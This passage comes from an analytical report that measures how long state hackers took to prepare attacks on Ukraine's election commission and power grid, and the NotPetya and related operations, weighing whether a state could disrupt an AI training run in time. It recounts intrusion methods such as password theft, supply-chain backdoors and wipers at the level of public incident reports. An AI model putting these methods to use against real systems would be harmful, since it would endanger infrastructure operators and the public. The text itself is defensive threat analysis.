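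On the more natural reading, a state went from choosing Sony as a target to causing a fairly precise disruption in less time than a short training run takes. This is important, though the attackers needed to know nothing about Sony's business beyond where its computers were.

### Ukraine's election commission, with 92 days' notice

The hackers who attacked Ukraine's Central Election Commission in 2014 had to meet a deadline set by Ukraine's parliament. The international observers' report, OSCE/ODIHR's *Ukraine, Early Presidential Election, 25 May 2014* (2014), states that President Yanukovych fell in February and that parliament called an early election on the 22nd for 25 May. That left 92 days to prepare to disrupt the election. Maschmeyer, who considers Russian military intelligence the most likely sponsor of the attack, dates the unexpected announcement to March, which would have left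 less time.

On 21 May a group called CyberBerkut disabled core parts of the commission's network. It deleted key files and left the vote-tallying system inoperable, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine election narrowly avoided 'wanton destruction' from hackers*. Koval, who headed the government's computer emergency response team at the time, writes in *Revolution Hacking* that the software for displaying the count in real time did not work properly for nearly 20 hours. Victor Zhora, a security expert who helped to repair the damage, told Maschmeyer that the outage lasted only "a few" hours.

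Maschmeyer writes that the group developed the operation within two months, but his summary table lists three months of preparation. Different starting points could account for the difference. Koval used internet traffic to date the start of the attackers' reconnaissance to mid-March, about 67 days before the disruption, whereas parliament's vote came 88 days before it.

Koval is describing reconnaissance rather than a break-in, so neither figure is an access lead time. Maschmeyer places the first compromise shortly after the election announcement, so the access lead time was probably about two months at most. But Koval's team also found advanced espionage malware on the network, which somebody could have planted before anyone expected the election. An anonymous security source also told the Kyiv Post that someone had partly switched off the commission's defences from the inside, and Ukraine's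 security service had earlier reported that the hack had elements of an inside job. An insider's help could have saved the hackers a lot of work.

The commission restored the system from backups before the vote. Maschmeyer reports that the hackers had missed the backups during reconnaissance, and he treats the attack as evidence that working faster reduces an attacker's control. The oversight fits that claim but is weak evidence for it, since attackers with plenty of time also make mistakes. Stuxnet's makers, for example, had years to prepare and still lost control of where the worm spread.

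Twelve minutes before the polls closed, Koval writes, the hackers also posted a picture on the commission's website announcing that the far-right leader Dmytro Yarosh had won. Ukrainian officials said instead that government experts removed a program carrying the false result 40 minutes before the results were due to go live. Russia's Channel One reportedly broadcast the false figures anyway, giving Yarosh 37 per cent of the vote when he had received about 1 per cent. Joseph Kiniry, an expert on voting security, told The Christian Science Monitor that there was no solid proof of such a program.

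The backups restored service before the vote, but from about 1 to 3 a.m. on election night, a flood of junk traffic blocked results on their way to the commission. OSCE/ODIHR records that many district commissions could not transmit their results, but attributes this to a "network failure" without mentioning an attack.

None of this could have changed who won, because Ukrainians vote on paper, officials check the votes by hand, and polling stations deliver the ballots physically. The attack hit the right target and was better timed to the political calendar than Shamoon, but it failed if the hackers wanted to stop the election or discredit it abroad. The political scientist Peter Ordeshook suggested that they had aimed the false result at people who already believed that extremists ran Ukraine. By that standard they may have had some success, though it would be nearly impossible to measure.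 They may also have been less careful about other victims. Koval reports that attackers compromised many other sites, including some that merely had the word "election" on them.

### Why a fixed date favours crude effects

Saboteurs with a deadline have to use whatever capabilities they have by then, while those without one can keep studying a system until they understand it. The ability to delete data usually comes first. Koval says the hackers had at least administrator-level access to the commission's network, which let them destroy files without knowing how the commission counted votes. To falsify the count convincingly, they would have had to learn how results travelled from the polling stations and how officials checked them, and the paper ballots would still have been an obstacle.

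Deletion can also do damage when the work is unfinished. A wiper that reaches half of an organisation's computers still causes a crisis, whereas an attack on a centrifuge that the hackers only half understand may do nothing, or may be discovered before it does any harm. Deletion is easier to schedule too, because a wiper works at any hour, while Stuxnet had to wait for the cascades to reach the right state. Hackers who finish a wiper early can therefore hold it back.

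CyberBerkut struck four days before the vote, which is odd because it gave the commission time to recover. The hackers may have feared being discovered if they waited, or thought that the damage was permanent.

The disadvantage of crude effects is that the victim notices immediately and starts repairs. Repairs took the commission less than a day and Aramco about ten days. Ten days is about a ninth of a 90-day training run, and much less than the six-week delay that Amodei called "very substantial". A wiper spreading through an AI company's offices is also unlikely to reach the training cluster. The attackers at Aramco did their damage in the offices, not in the control systems the company had protected most carefully.

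A saboteur could make the loss much worse by also destroying the saved copies of the half-trained model. But they would have to find every copy beforehand, and the hackers in Ukraine, who had about two months to prepare, missed the backups.

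## The attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016

Cutting off a region's electricity takes more knowledge than deleting office files, but less than secretly wearing out centrifuges. Hackers did this in Ukraine on 23 December 2015 and 17 December 2016. Researchers attribute both attacks to Sandworm, a group they link to Russia, so comparing them gives some idea of how much time a team saves when it attacks the same kind of target twice.

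Ukraine's security service immediately blamed Russia for the first attack, but the attribution is not certain. The American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton reconstructed the attack in *When the Lights Went Out* (2016) and found no conclusive technical evidence that Russia was responsible. The firm still considered a state-backed group highly likely, because the hackers invested heavily in the operation and made no apparent money from it.

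### Six hours without power

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, parts of Ivano-Frankivsk, a city in western Ukraine, lost power. E&E News' *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* describes control-room staff watching helplessly as hackers moved the cursors on their screens and shut down substations. The hackers attacked three electricity distributors: Prykarpattyaoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo in the west, and Kyivoblenergo, which serves the region around the capital. About 225,000 customers lost power, some of them for six hours.

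Early counts of the substations were too low. The E-ISAC report gave a minimum of 27 for all three companies, but Kyivoblenergo alone reported 30. Lee and Conway, who helped write the E-ISAC report, later put the total at more than 50 in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*.

The hackers opened the circuit breakers by logging in with stolen passwords and giving the same commands that an operator would give. Much of the early reporting blamed the outage on malware, because all three companies had found BlackEnergy, a program for controlling an infected computer remotely, and KillDisk, a wiper. E-ISAC points out that neither program contained anything that could open a breaker. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the American government's response team for industrial systems, supports this account. The alert is based on interviews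 at six Ukrainian organisations, since the American investigators could not independently review the technical evidence.

Using the operators' own controls saved the hackers a lot of work. They didn't have to write software to command the breakers, because the companies already had it. The control-room screens would also have shown them how the equipment was connected. But someone had to work each set of controls by hand. According to Lee and Conway, this took 20 people and 45 minutes.

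Workers ended the outage after six hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Lee and Conway think this quick recovery mainly shows that Ukrainian operators still knew how to run the grid manually, and that people often misread it as a success for the companies' defences. Although customers had power again, the companies went without their automated controls for almost a year.

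### Months inside the networks

Booz Allen Hamilton puts the malicious emails and first infections of the 2015 attack between May 2014 and June 2015. It puts nearly all the remaining preparation between June and December 2015, including stealing passwords, entering the control networks and writing software to damage substation equipment.

The June boundary is approximate. It comes from counting back six months from the December outage, because Ukraine's deputy energy minister had said that the hackers gained access at least that long before it. Nobody observed the hackers moving from one step to the next in June.

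The hackers used stolen passwords to get past the firewalls between the companies' office networks and their control networks. Employees could connect to the control networks remotely with only a password, so the hackers did not need to search for technical weaknesses. They did need to find the employees who had this access, which probably took more patience than skill.

It is harder to estimate how long the hackers took to learn three different control systems. E-ISAC notes that anyone could have found each company's supplier by searching the web, so the hackers may have started studying the systems before they had access to them. They still needed access to learn which substations each system controlled and how to reach them.

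The most technical part of the work was delaying the recovery. Each substation had devices that passed on commands from the control room, and the hackers wrote faulty software that permanently disabled them. They had to find out which devices the companies used before they could write and test the software. They also scheduled the backup power for some of the companies' servers to fail, and set the wiper to erase computers once the breakers were open. Otherwise, operators might have reversed the outage from their desks as soon as they regained control. A state willing to accept a very short outage could presumably have skipped several weeks of work, or perhaps months.

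The hackers were also lucky. Maschmeyer reports that all the affected companies discovered the intrusion months before the outage, but that none reported it or acted on it. A victim that responded would have forced the hackers to work faster or start again.

### Six months or nineteen

Estimates of how long the first attack took differ by more than a factor of three.

| Clock starts at | Date | Time until the outage |
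|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails to Prykarpattyaoblenergo | 12 May 2014 | 590 days (19 months) |
| Entry into control systems, according to Maschmeyer | October 2014 | About 14 months |
| Malicious emails to electricity companies in western Ukraine | Late March 2015 | About 270 days (9 months) |
| Latest entry that fits E-ISAC's "more than six months" | 23 June 2015 | 183 days (6 months) |

Booz Allen Hamilton alone gives several figures for the length of the campaign. It refers to a "yearlong campaign", to hackers who worked for "nearly a year", and to an 18-month campaign that includes related attacks on other industries. SecurityWeek covered its findings under the headline *Ukraine Power Grid Attacks Part of a 2-Year Campaign*.

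Maschmeyer counts 19 months from the emails of 12 May 2014, which Booz Allen Hamilton also reports. He says somebody opened the attachment, which let Sandworm into the companies' office networks. If the hackers used that access in December 2015, 19 months is the access lead time. Otherwise, they must have broken in again later, and 19 months is at most a campaign lead time.

There are several reasons to doubt that the 2014 emails provided the access used in 2015. The emails contained information about Ukraine's railways, and the hackers sent similar ones to all six state railway operators on the same day, so an electricity company may have been a secondary target. Booz Allen Hamilton names only one of the three distributors as a recipient. The 2014 emails also used a different method, hiding a program behind an icon in a Word document. The infections that led to the outage began when employees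 enabled macros, which are small programs inside Office files.

The emails of late March 2015 fit the evidence better. They used macros to install BlackEnergy and went to electricity companies in western Ukraine. E-ISAC also traces the intrusions to a campaign that spring. Kyivoblenergo is not in western Ukraine, so it may have received other emails that nobody has reported. The hackers could also have kept access to Prykarpattyaoblenergo from 2014, but no published evidence shows that they did. The most likely time from first access to disruption is therefore nine months, and the upper limit is 19 months.

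Maschmeyer's date for entry into the control systems is even less well supported. In October 2014 the security company iSight reported that Sandworm was attacking energy providers through a previously unknown flaw in Windows, and other researchers found that the group had identified a weakness in a type of control-room software. These findings show the hackers' interests and abilities, but not that they had entered the control network of any of the three distributors. Booz Allen Hamilton's range of June to December 2015 is more plausible, and would mean that the hackers had access to the control systems for less than about seven months before the disruption.

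It is also unclear how much of this time was preparation. E-ISAC could not tell whether the hackers broke into so many organisations in order to attack the grid, or thought of attacking the grid because they had got in. The attack on Ukraine's television broadcasters suggests that the hackers sometimes waited. According to Booz Allen Hamilton, they gained access to the broadcasters in May 2015 and wiped data there on 24 and 25 October, when Ukraine was holding elections. Wiping data rarely takes five months of work, as the Sony attack showed, so they had probably been waiting for the elections.

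On 21 and 22 November 2015, saboteurs damaged the pylons that carried electricity from Ukraine to Crimea, which Russia had annexed the year before. Booz Allen Hamilton lists retaliation for this among the possible motives for the power cut, and Maschmeyer finds it plausible but unproven. If the power cut was retaliation, the order came at most 32 days before it. The hackers would have had their access, and probably some of their tools, well before then.

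The difference between six and nine months matters for a long training run. An attacker who needed 183 days could disrupt a 260-day run, but one who needed 270 days would be 10 days too late. Neither would be ready in time to disrupt a 90-day run.

### How precise the first attack was

The 2015 attack meets the tests of precision better than Olympic Games did. The hackers hit the companies they had prepared for, and timed the attacks to strike all three within half an hour. There is little sign that the outage operation itself caused damage elsewhere. ICS-CERT found that the hackers had also broken into three other organisations, whose operations were not affected.

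The attack succeeded if the hackers wanted to cut the power and make it hard to restore. Booz Allen Hamilton thinks they more likely wanted to send a message to the Ukrainian government. As a message, the attack had a mixed reception. Maschmeyer found that it affected less than 1 per cent of the population and that the lost electricity was about 0.015 per cent of a day's use. Only a few Ukrainian news outlets covered it, none on the front page, though Western media treated it as an act of war.

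On balance, this was one of the clearest cases on record of a cyber attack precisely disrupting a physical system. It took several times as long to prepare as the Sony attack.

### Industroyer, the automated version

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation near Kyiv lost power. It belonged to Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, and was part of the network that carries electricity in bulk to distributors, a level above the substations attacked in 2015. Maschmeyer puts the loss at 202.9 megawatts, which he estimates could supply around 600,000 Ukrainian households. He based that figure on average consumption, not a count of homes that lost power. Having learned from the 2015 attack, Ukrenergo switched to manual control and restored all the power within 75 minutes.

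This time the hackers used malware to open the breakers. The security company ESET called it Industroyer, and Dragos, an industrial security company that Lee heads, called it CRASHOVERRIDE. According to E-ISAC, ESET thought there was a "high probability" that the malware had caused the outage. *Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018) uses logs and other forensic records to reconstruct how the hackers put the malware in place.

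Industroyer sent commands directly to substation equipment in the standard formats that grid control systems use. It had a separate module for each of four formats, so the hackers could choose whichever suited the equipment. A launcher started a module at a time written into the program. Two hours later, the launcher started a wiper, which deleted the files that engineers would need to restore the control system. In Lee and Conway's comparison, work that had taken 20 people 45 minutes in 2015 took 45 seconds with Industroyer.

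That comparison makes the progress on lead times sound greater than it was, because opening the breakers three-quarters of an hour faster hardly shortens an operation that takes months. Slowik found that the rest of the intrusion was fairly ordinary. The hackers stole passwords, logged in as legitimate users, and relied mostly on tools that were already on the machines or freely available.

More importantly, the hackers could reuse the program. Some of its modules were unnecessary for the attack on Kyiv, and Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* describes the malware as a framework for attacking other countries' grids too. A team of 20 people has to learn each new control system, whereas a program that already supports the equipment's communication protocols mainly needs a list of targets. The hackers would still have to get the program onto the right computers.

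### From 31 months to 16 days

Like the invented attack on the water company, the 2016 attack has a different lead time for each starting point.

| Clock starts at | Days until the outage | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Emails to Prykarpattyaoblenergo, 12 May 2014 | 950 (31 months) | Campaign lead time, including the first attack |
| Outage of 23 December 2015 | 360 | Campaign lead time, excluding the first attack |
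| Possible malicious emails, January 2016 | 333 if sent on 19 January | Longest likely access lead time |
| Access to the office network, by October 2016 | 47 to 77 | Shortest possible access lead time |
| Activity in the control network, 1 December 2016 | 16 | Control lead time |

Maschmeyer gives the longest figure, 31 months. He counts both attacks from the emails of May 2014, adding the 12 months between the outages to the 19 months before the first. Counting this way makes sense if the 2015 attack was practice for the one in 2016. But the 2014 emails are a doubtful starting point even for the first attack, and they did not go to the company that the hackers struck in the second.

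Slowik says that the hackers may have entered Ukrenergo's network through malicious emails sent as early as January 2016. He doesn't identify the emails, but Booz Allen Hamilton describes a likely candidate. On 19 and 20 January, about 100 organisations, many of them energy companies, received malicious emails that appeared to come from Ukrenergo. This connection is only a guess, because impersonating Ukrenergo doesn't show that the hackers broke into its network. One of the backdoors used in the 2016 intrusion also resembles samples from that January, though Slowik isn't sure that only these hackers used it.

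The evidence is firmer for October. Slowik concludes that the hackers had established themselves in the office network no later than that month. He gives no day, so entry in October would mean a lead time of 47 to 77 days, which is shorter than a 90-day training run. But the hackers may have entered earlier, so the true access lead time could be anything from 47 to about 333 days, a range that includes the lengths of both reference runs. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that Russian hackers prepared an attack on a national grid within two or three months.

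The 16 days before the outage are much better documented. At 1:28 a.m. on 1 December, the hackers created new accounts on a computer that gave them a way into the control network. By 1:29 they had turned off its event log. Activity then slowed until 12 December, when they tried one administrator's password on more than 100 named machines. Slowik infers from the list of names that they had already explored the network thoroughly, though the logs that could prove it are missing. They started copying Industroyer to its targets around 16 December, and the power went off the next day.

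Like any control lead time, the 16 days exclude work done before the hackers entered the control network. They had presumably written most of Industroyer by then, and nobody outside the group knows when they started. Counting from the burst of activity on 12 December would give only five days.

### The damage the hackers may have wanted

The 2016 outage was shorter than the 2015 one, even though the hackers had better tools. Slowik attributes this to mistakes they made while attempting something much worse.

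Slowik's argument concerns protective relays, which disconnect electrical equipment when the current becomes dangerous. Besides Industroyer's main modules, the hackers had a tool for disabling a particular make of relay. Slowik's 2018 paper treated this tool as one more way to slow the recovery. According to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*, his reassessment the following year argued instead that the hackers expected Ukrenergo to restore power while the relays were out of action, so that a surge would damage unprotected equipment. Dragos describes the power cut in this interpretation as only an initial step.

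Ukrainian operators ended the first outage by quickly reconnecting the grid by hand. If Slowik is right, the 2016 plan would have exploited that response. The wiper would have hidden the state of the grid from the control room, and the faster the operators reconnected it, the greater the danger would have been.

The relay tool failed because it sent its messages to the wrong addresses. The hackers couldn't correct the addresses during the attack because they had built them into the program. SecurityWeek also reports that the hackers tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems but reached fewer than they intended. Slowik thinks a successful attack could have caused a wider outage than the one in 2015, lasting months or longer. But he says the attack might have failed even without the errors, because a transmission network has other safeguards.

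This is a good explanation of why the tool was there, but it infers the motive from the program's design. A Ukrainian official told Maschmeyer instead that the attack was mainly meant to cause psychological distress shortly before Christmas. The date fits that motive better than the hour does, since the outage came when most people were asleep. The Ukrainian media also barely covered it.

The attack clearly hit an intended target, and there is no sign of significant damage elsewhere. The hackers also had good control over the timing, because they had written the start times into the program. Before the first outage, they had prepared another module and set it to run on 20 December. But on either explanation, they probably did not achieve their intended effect, so the attack doesn't qualify as a precise disruption. Even if evidence emerged that they first broke in during October, it would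 not be an example of a precise attack prepared within 90 days.

A single trial on a real relay would probably have exposed the address error. The hackers had probably tested their tools before the 2015 attack, so it is odd that they seem not to have done so in 2016. They may have been rushing to strike before the end of the year, or they may have been careless with a tool they added late.

### What the second attack inherited

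The 2016 attack most clearly drew on earlier experience. Slowik reports that the attackers, a team Dragos calls Electrum, may have previously developed industrial tools for Sandworm. Such a team would have known how a control room responds to an attack, that operators could restore power by hand unless something stopped them, and that ordinary password theft was enough to get from an office into a control network.

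Much of the earlier work was useless against the new target, though. Passwords for the three distributors would not work on Ukrenergo's network, and the hackers had to map its computers afresh. They also could not reuse what they had learned about the distributors' control screens, because Industroyer bypassed such screens. The confidence and methods they gained from the first attack may have been more useful to them than any work they had finished for it.

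It is therefore hard to say how much time the group saved. If the second attack depended on everything the group had done since 2014, a newcomer would need 31 months to repeat it. If it owed almost nothing to the first attack, a newcomer could manage it in a year or less. Industroyer's programmers may also have begun before December 2015, while their colleagues were still preparing to open breakers by hand, so building it could have taken longer than the 12 months between the attacks.

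This uncertainty also affects Maschmeyer's broader argument. He attributes the longer preparation in 2016 to the attack's potentially greater intensity, as his trilemma predicts. The comparison supports him if the 2016 attack took 31 months to prepare and the 2015 attack took 19. But measured from entry into the victim's network, the 2016 attack took between 47 and 333 days and the 2015 attack probably took about 270, so the 2016 attack may well have been faster. In that case, the errors of 2016 would still fit the trilemma, but as a result of haste.

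When a state attacks one target, the owners of similar targets can learn from it. Ukrenergo's staff had seen what happened to the distributors in 2015 and knew to switch to manual control, which helps to explain why the 2016 outage lasted 75 minutes instead of six hours.

Lee and Conway are more worried about the ready-made tools that future attackers will have. They argue that infrastructure used to be defensible partly because every site was different and hackers had to adapt each attack. Sites are now becoming more alike. They point to PIPEDREAM, a set of tools that investigators found before anyone had deployed it, and say that it could work in almost any industrial setting, including data centres. Lee's company sells protection against such tools, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But if they are right, attackers could use existing tools for much of the technical work,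 and preparation time would depend mainly on how long it took to gain access and explore the target's systems.

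## NotPetya, Triton and the argument that speed costs control, 2017–2021

Six months after the second grid attack, Sandworm carried out a far larger operation with less preparation. On 27 June 2017 it released NotPetya, a wiper that looked like ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them). Paying did not help, because the attackers could not unlock the files. About three-quarters of the targets were in Ukraine, but the damage reached 65 countries, including Russia.

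Maschmeyer uses NotPetya as evidence that hackers who want a large effect quickly have to give up control over it. If he is right, a state that rushed to sabotage a training run would probably fail or hit bystanders. His argument depends on how long NotPetya took to prepare and on whether haste caused the damage outside Ukraine.

### One supplier and thousands of customers

The attackers reached their victims through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program for accounting and sending tax information to the government. About 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses used it, according to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* (2017), a report by security researchers whom M.E.Doc's maker gave access to investigate. The program regularly checked its maker's server for updates. The attackers hid a backdoor, a secret way of controlling a computer, inside genuine updates that customers then installed.

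ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) covers every M.E.Doc update from that year and identifies at least three that contained the backdoor. Cisco Talos later confirmed ESET's dates. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of six Russian military intelligence officers gives almost the same dates and adds allegations about what the attackers did between them.

| Date | Event | Days before release | Source |
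|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Sandworm starts to develop NotPetya | 178 to 208 | Maschmeyer |
| January to March 2017 | It tries out a similar supply-chain method on two financial institutions | 88 to 177 | Maschmeyer |
| Around April 2017 | The officers study M.E.Doc and the company numbers it uses | Up to about 87 | US Department of Justice |
| 14 April | First tampered update | 74 | ESET |
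| 15 May | Second tampered update | 43 | ESET |
| 17 May | A clean update removes the backdoor | 41 | ESET |
| 18 May | The attackers send out different ransomware, known as XData | 40 | ESET |
| 21 or 22 June | Third tampered update | 5 or 6 | US Department of Justice, ESET |
| 27 June | Release of NotPetya | 0 | All |

NotPetya struck 74 days after the first tampered update, which is less time than a 90-day training run. The attackers must have entered M.E.Doc's network before that update, but nobody has published a date. Cisco Talos found that they had stolen an administrator's password, but it had no server logs for April or May. ESET assumes that the attackers had the program's source code and time to learn it. That is hard to reconcile with the American allegation that they began to study M.E.Doc around April, which would have left them about two weeks before the first tampered update.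 They had probably been inside the company for longer. Getting in may not have been hard, since Ukrainian authorities told reporters that the company had last updated its server in February 2013.

For most victims that used M.E.Doc, the attackers had working access for less than a week before they destroyed the data. The clean update of 17 May had removed the backdoor from customers' computers, and they downloaded the backdoor again on 21 or 22 June at the earliest. The interval was shorter for victims without M.E.Doc. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, caught NotPetya through its connection to another infected organisation a little over two hours after the attack began in Ukraine.

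Maschmeyer gives six months because he starts in December 2016, when Sandworm released an earlier self-spreading worm that could encrypt data. He also puts the compromise of M.E.Doc at "by May 2017", although the tampered update of 14 April shows it happened some weeks earlier. This does not affect his total. Six months is a campaign lead time, and it fits within a 260-day run but not a 90-day one. A team that already had a working worm and only needed a way to deliver it, as was more or less true of Sandworm by April 2017, would come closer to the 74 days.

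The last step was quick. On 27 June somebody logged in to M.E.Doc's server with the stolen password, and within 15 minutes customers' update requests were going to a server in France that sent back the wiper. New infections continued for about three hours and 20 minutes. The attackers then restored the original settings, and by evening someone had erased the French server.

### Damage in 65 countries

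Ukraine's cyber police confirmed that NotPetya had affected more than 2,000 companies in the country. A security expert there told Maschmeyer that it had disabled around 500,000 computers, an estimate based on the large firms he had helped. Maschmeyer puts the cost at about 0.5 per cent of Ukraine's GDP for 2017.

Companies abroad also suffered large losses. FedEx spent about $400 million dealing with the attack at its subsidiary TNT Express, and a large American drug company spent more than $500 million. The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack* (2020) describes prolonged shutdowns of business networks at the shipping company Maersk Line and at APM Terminals. Heritage Valley lost critical systems, including those for surgery and cardiology, for about a week, and some administrative systems for almost a month. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian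 GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* reports estimates of the worldwide cost as high as $10 billion.

The attackers could have sent the wiper only to companies they had chosen. Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has an identifying number, and the backdoor collected these numbers from M.E.Doc's files. The US Department of Justice alleges that the attackers looked some of them up to learn which organisations had installed a tampered update. The attackers nevertheless sent the wiper to any M.E.Doc customer whose computer requested an update during those three hours, and it spread from there without further instructions.

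The same shortcuts made the operation both quick and imprecise. M.E.Doc's customers already trusted its updates, so the attackers did not have to deceive someone at each company. The worm found other computers and stole passwords automatically, so nobody had to explore each network by hand, as hackers had done for months at Sony and the Ukrainian electricity companies. But exploring a network is also how attackers learn what it is connected to. Sandworm could tell which company it had reached, but could hardly have known which hospitals and shipping lines had links to that company's computers.

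The attackers may not have minded how far NotPetya spread. Maschmeyer quotes ESET's *TeleBots are back* (2017), which says that they "underestimated the malware's spreading capabilities". The American indictment says that they designed NotPetya to spread to connected networks, and that several of the officers celebrated afterwards. They may have wanted it to spread but not expected it to go so far. But if they didn't care about foreign victims, more time would not have made the attack more precise.

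The attackers had good control over NotPetya's timing. They released it on the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day and could turn the delivery on and off. It did serious economic damage to Ukraine, which was probably the intention, but it caused too much damage elsewhere to count as a precise disruption.

Triton, malware that came to light at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, was a much narrower operation. The hackers aimed it at the plant's safety equipment, which shuts machinery down when conditions become dangerous. They had to get into one plant and understand one kind of controller, which they could not do with an update sent to thousands of firms. Even so, the malware shut the plant down by mistake and was then discovered before the hackers could do anything worse, so a narrow target does not guarantee control. But Triton is poor evidence about speed, because the date of the hackers'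 first entry is too uncertain to give a reliable lead time.

### Why secrecy takes time

Maschmeyer explains such failures by treating hacking as a form of subversion, by which he means secretly exploiting weaknesses in a system of rules so that the system works against its owners. Hackers do this to computers, as Cold War spies did to ministries and political parties. He argues that subversion is slow and unreliable for both because they depend on secrecy and on systems that belong to someone else.

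In the trilemma, speed is the time from the start of an operation until it produces effects. Intensity combines scope, which is how severe the effect is for each victim, with scale, which is the number of victims. Control covers both the system the attackers have entered and the effects they cause through it. Maschmeyer judges control by whether the victim discovered the operation early, whether the operation failed to produce its effect, how long the victim took to undo the effect, and how much damage the operation caused elsewhere.

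The delay starts because attackers depend on the victim's systems, which other people designed. They have to find a weakness in a system, learn how the system behaves and write code to exploit it, which can take months. A spy who gets stuck can sometimes blackmail an employee or force a door, but hackers cannot use force to override the logic of a program.

The need for secrecy slows hackers further. Soldiers on a secret mission can keep fighting after the enemy notices them, but a victim who notices hackers can change passwords, repair the weakness and delete the malware. The hackers therefore have to stay hidden until the attack takes effect.

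To do more damage, hackers need to reach further into a victim's systems or into more victims' systems, which gives them more to learn and more people a chance to notice them. Systems that could cause serious damage are also likely to be better protected. Hackers can lower the risk by working more slowly. If they hurry, they know less about the system when they strike, and it may not respond or may respond in a way they did not plan. Maschmeyer's early example of unplanned effects is the Morris worm of 1988, which was meant to map the internet harmlessly but spread by itself and used up so much capacity that it caused massive disruption.

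He derives four hypotheses from this:

- H1: increasing speed tends to reduce intensity and control.
- H2: increasing intensity tends to reduce speed and control.
- H3: increasing control tends to reduce intensity and speed.
- H4: increasing two of the variables tends to reduce the third twice as much.

These are tendencies, and Maschmeyer allows for "unicorn" cases in which hackers are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky. He tests the hypotheses on five Russian operations against Ukraine.

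| Operation | Preparation (months) | Intensity | Control | Hypothesis it supports, according to Maschmeyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 | Low scale, high scope | Partial effect, undone within 20 hours | H4 |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 | High scale, high scope | Early discovery, effect undone within 6 hours | H2 |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 | High scale, highest scope | Early discovery, partial effect, undone within 75 minutes | H2 |
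| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 | Highest scale, medium scope | Early discovery, lasting effect, damage elsewhere | H4 |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 | Low scale, low scope | No early discovery, controlled spread | H3 |

Of the five operations, Maschmeyer credits only BadRabbit with good control. Sandworm released it on 24 October 2017, using largely the same code as NotPetya. This time victims had to click on a fake software update, and the attackers could reverse the encryption. It affected only about 200 targets. He concludes that the attackers had learned from NotPetya and regained control, but that this took them twice as long and the attack hardly mattered.

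### How well five cases support the theory

Maschmeyer acknowledges that none of the five cases tests H1. This is a serious gap because H1 is the simplest form of the claim that speed reduces control. In both of his fast cases, the election attack and NotPetya, the attackers also wanted intense effects, so the evidence covers only attackers who try to be quick and do a lot of damage at the same time.

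The cases also show no simple link between speed and loss of control. Victims discovered the two slowest operations early, but not the fastest one. Maschmeyer could reply that the slow operations were more intense, and that his hypotheses hold only when other things are equal. But other things are hardly ever equal across five cases with three variables, and almost any pattern would fit at least one of the hypotheses.

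Some of his scores are also open to dispute. He rates the 2016 grid attack highest in scope because of the physical damage it might have done, although he accepts that its actual effects were milder than those of the 2015 attack. If he had scored the actual effects, the operation he says took longest would have been both weaker and less controlled than its predecessor, and H2 would lose much of its support. For NotPetya, he counts an unexpected clean update as a sign of lost control and dates it to a few days before the release. But his source, ESET, was describing an update on 17 May, and suggested that it spoiled the next day's XData attack because most customers no longer had the backdoor. The attackers restored the backdoor in June without any trouble.

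NotPetya and BadRabbit shared an attacker and most of their code, so comparing them should be the best test of the argument, but BadRabbit's timeline weakens it. Maschmeyer dates the start of work on BadRabbit to around September 2016, earlier than his start date for NotPetya. About nine months of that work came before NotPetya's release, so the attackers cannot have spent it correcting NotPetya's mistakes. They had only the 119 days between the two releases to do that. The September date comes from a report by the security company RiskIQ, whose title describes a long campaign of target selection, which is different from writing malware. Calling BadRabbit well controlled is also odd, given that 65 per cent of its victims were in Russia.

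Another weakness is that speed is measured from the start of development rather than from first access, and the two grid attacks show why this matters. The US Department of Justice says that the attackers entered the network of the company they hit in December 2016 around April, 231 to 260 days before the attack. If that is correct, Sandworm took longer than two or three months to prepare it. But about eight months from first access is close to the seven to nine months of the 2015 attack, so the gap between Maschmeyer's figures of 19 and 31 months almost disappears.

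Sandworm carried out four of the five operations. Maschmeyer defends his choice of Ukraine as a hard test for his theory. He argues that the attackers were skilled, had years to practise and knew the language, and that Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, so if these attackers could not escape the trilemma, others probably can't either. This argument is reasonable about skill but weaker on control, because he also describes Russia as highly tolerant of risk, and a group that doesn't worry about bystanders will hit more of them at any speed. A more cautious service might have produced different results with the same amount of preparation.

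Cases outside his table also fit his argument poorly. The American indictment describes an attack by the same unit on Ukraine's State Treasury Service and Ministry of Finance. An administrator at the treasury opened a malicious spreadsheet around October 2016. The attackers then used a dedicated connection between the two institutions to enter the ministry, and on 6 December they released a wiper at both. The attack blocked about 150,000 electronic transactions while Ukraine was preparing its year-end pension payments. If the October date is right, the access lead time was between 36 and 66 days.

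The treasury attack was a fast operation that hit important targets at a damaging moment, and the indictment does not mention other victims. Like the Sony attack, it is a plausible example of a fairly precise disruption within the length of a short training run, although the attackers' intended effect is unproven. They saved time by updating a wiper they had used against the power companies a year earlier. There is little sign of the loss of control that H1 predicts for a fast operation, although Maschmeyer could say that the effects were modest, as H1 also predicts.

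His measure of intensity is meant to test whether hacking can shift the balance of power between states, so he counts an attack on a single organisation as low in scale. Low scale is no disadvantage to someone sabotaging a training run, who has one target and needs to affect it severely, quickly and accurately. The trilemma still suggests that this will be difficult, but NotPetya is a poor guide to how difficult, because the attackers lost control of it mainly through its scale.

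### Healey's objections and Maschmeyer's reply

Jason Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, finds the trade-offs between speed, intensity and control convincing but disputes what follows from them. He argues that they apply to nearly all hacking, including theft. Bomber crews in the Second World War also had to balance all three. Finding the trade-offs in Ukraine therefore does not prove that subversion causes them.

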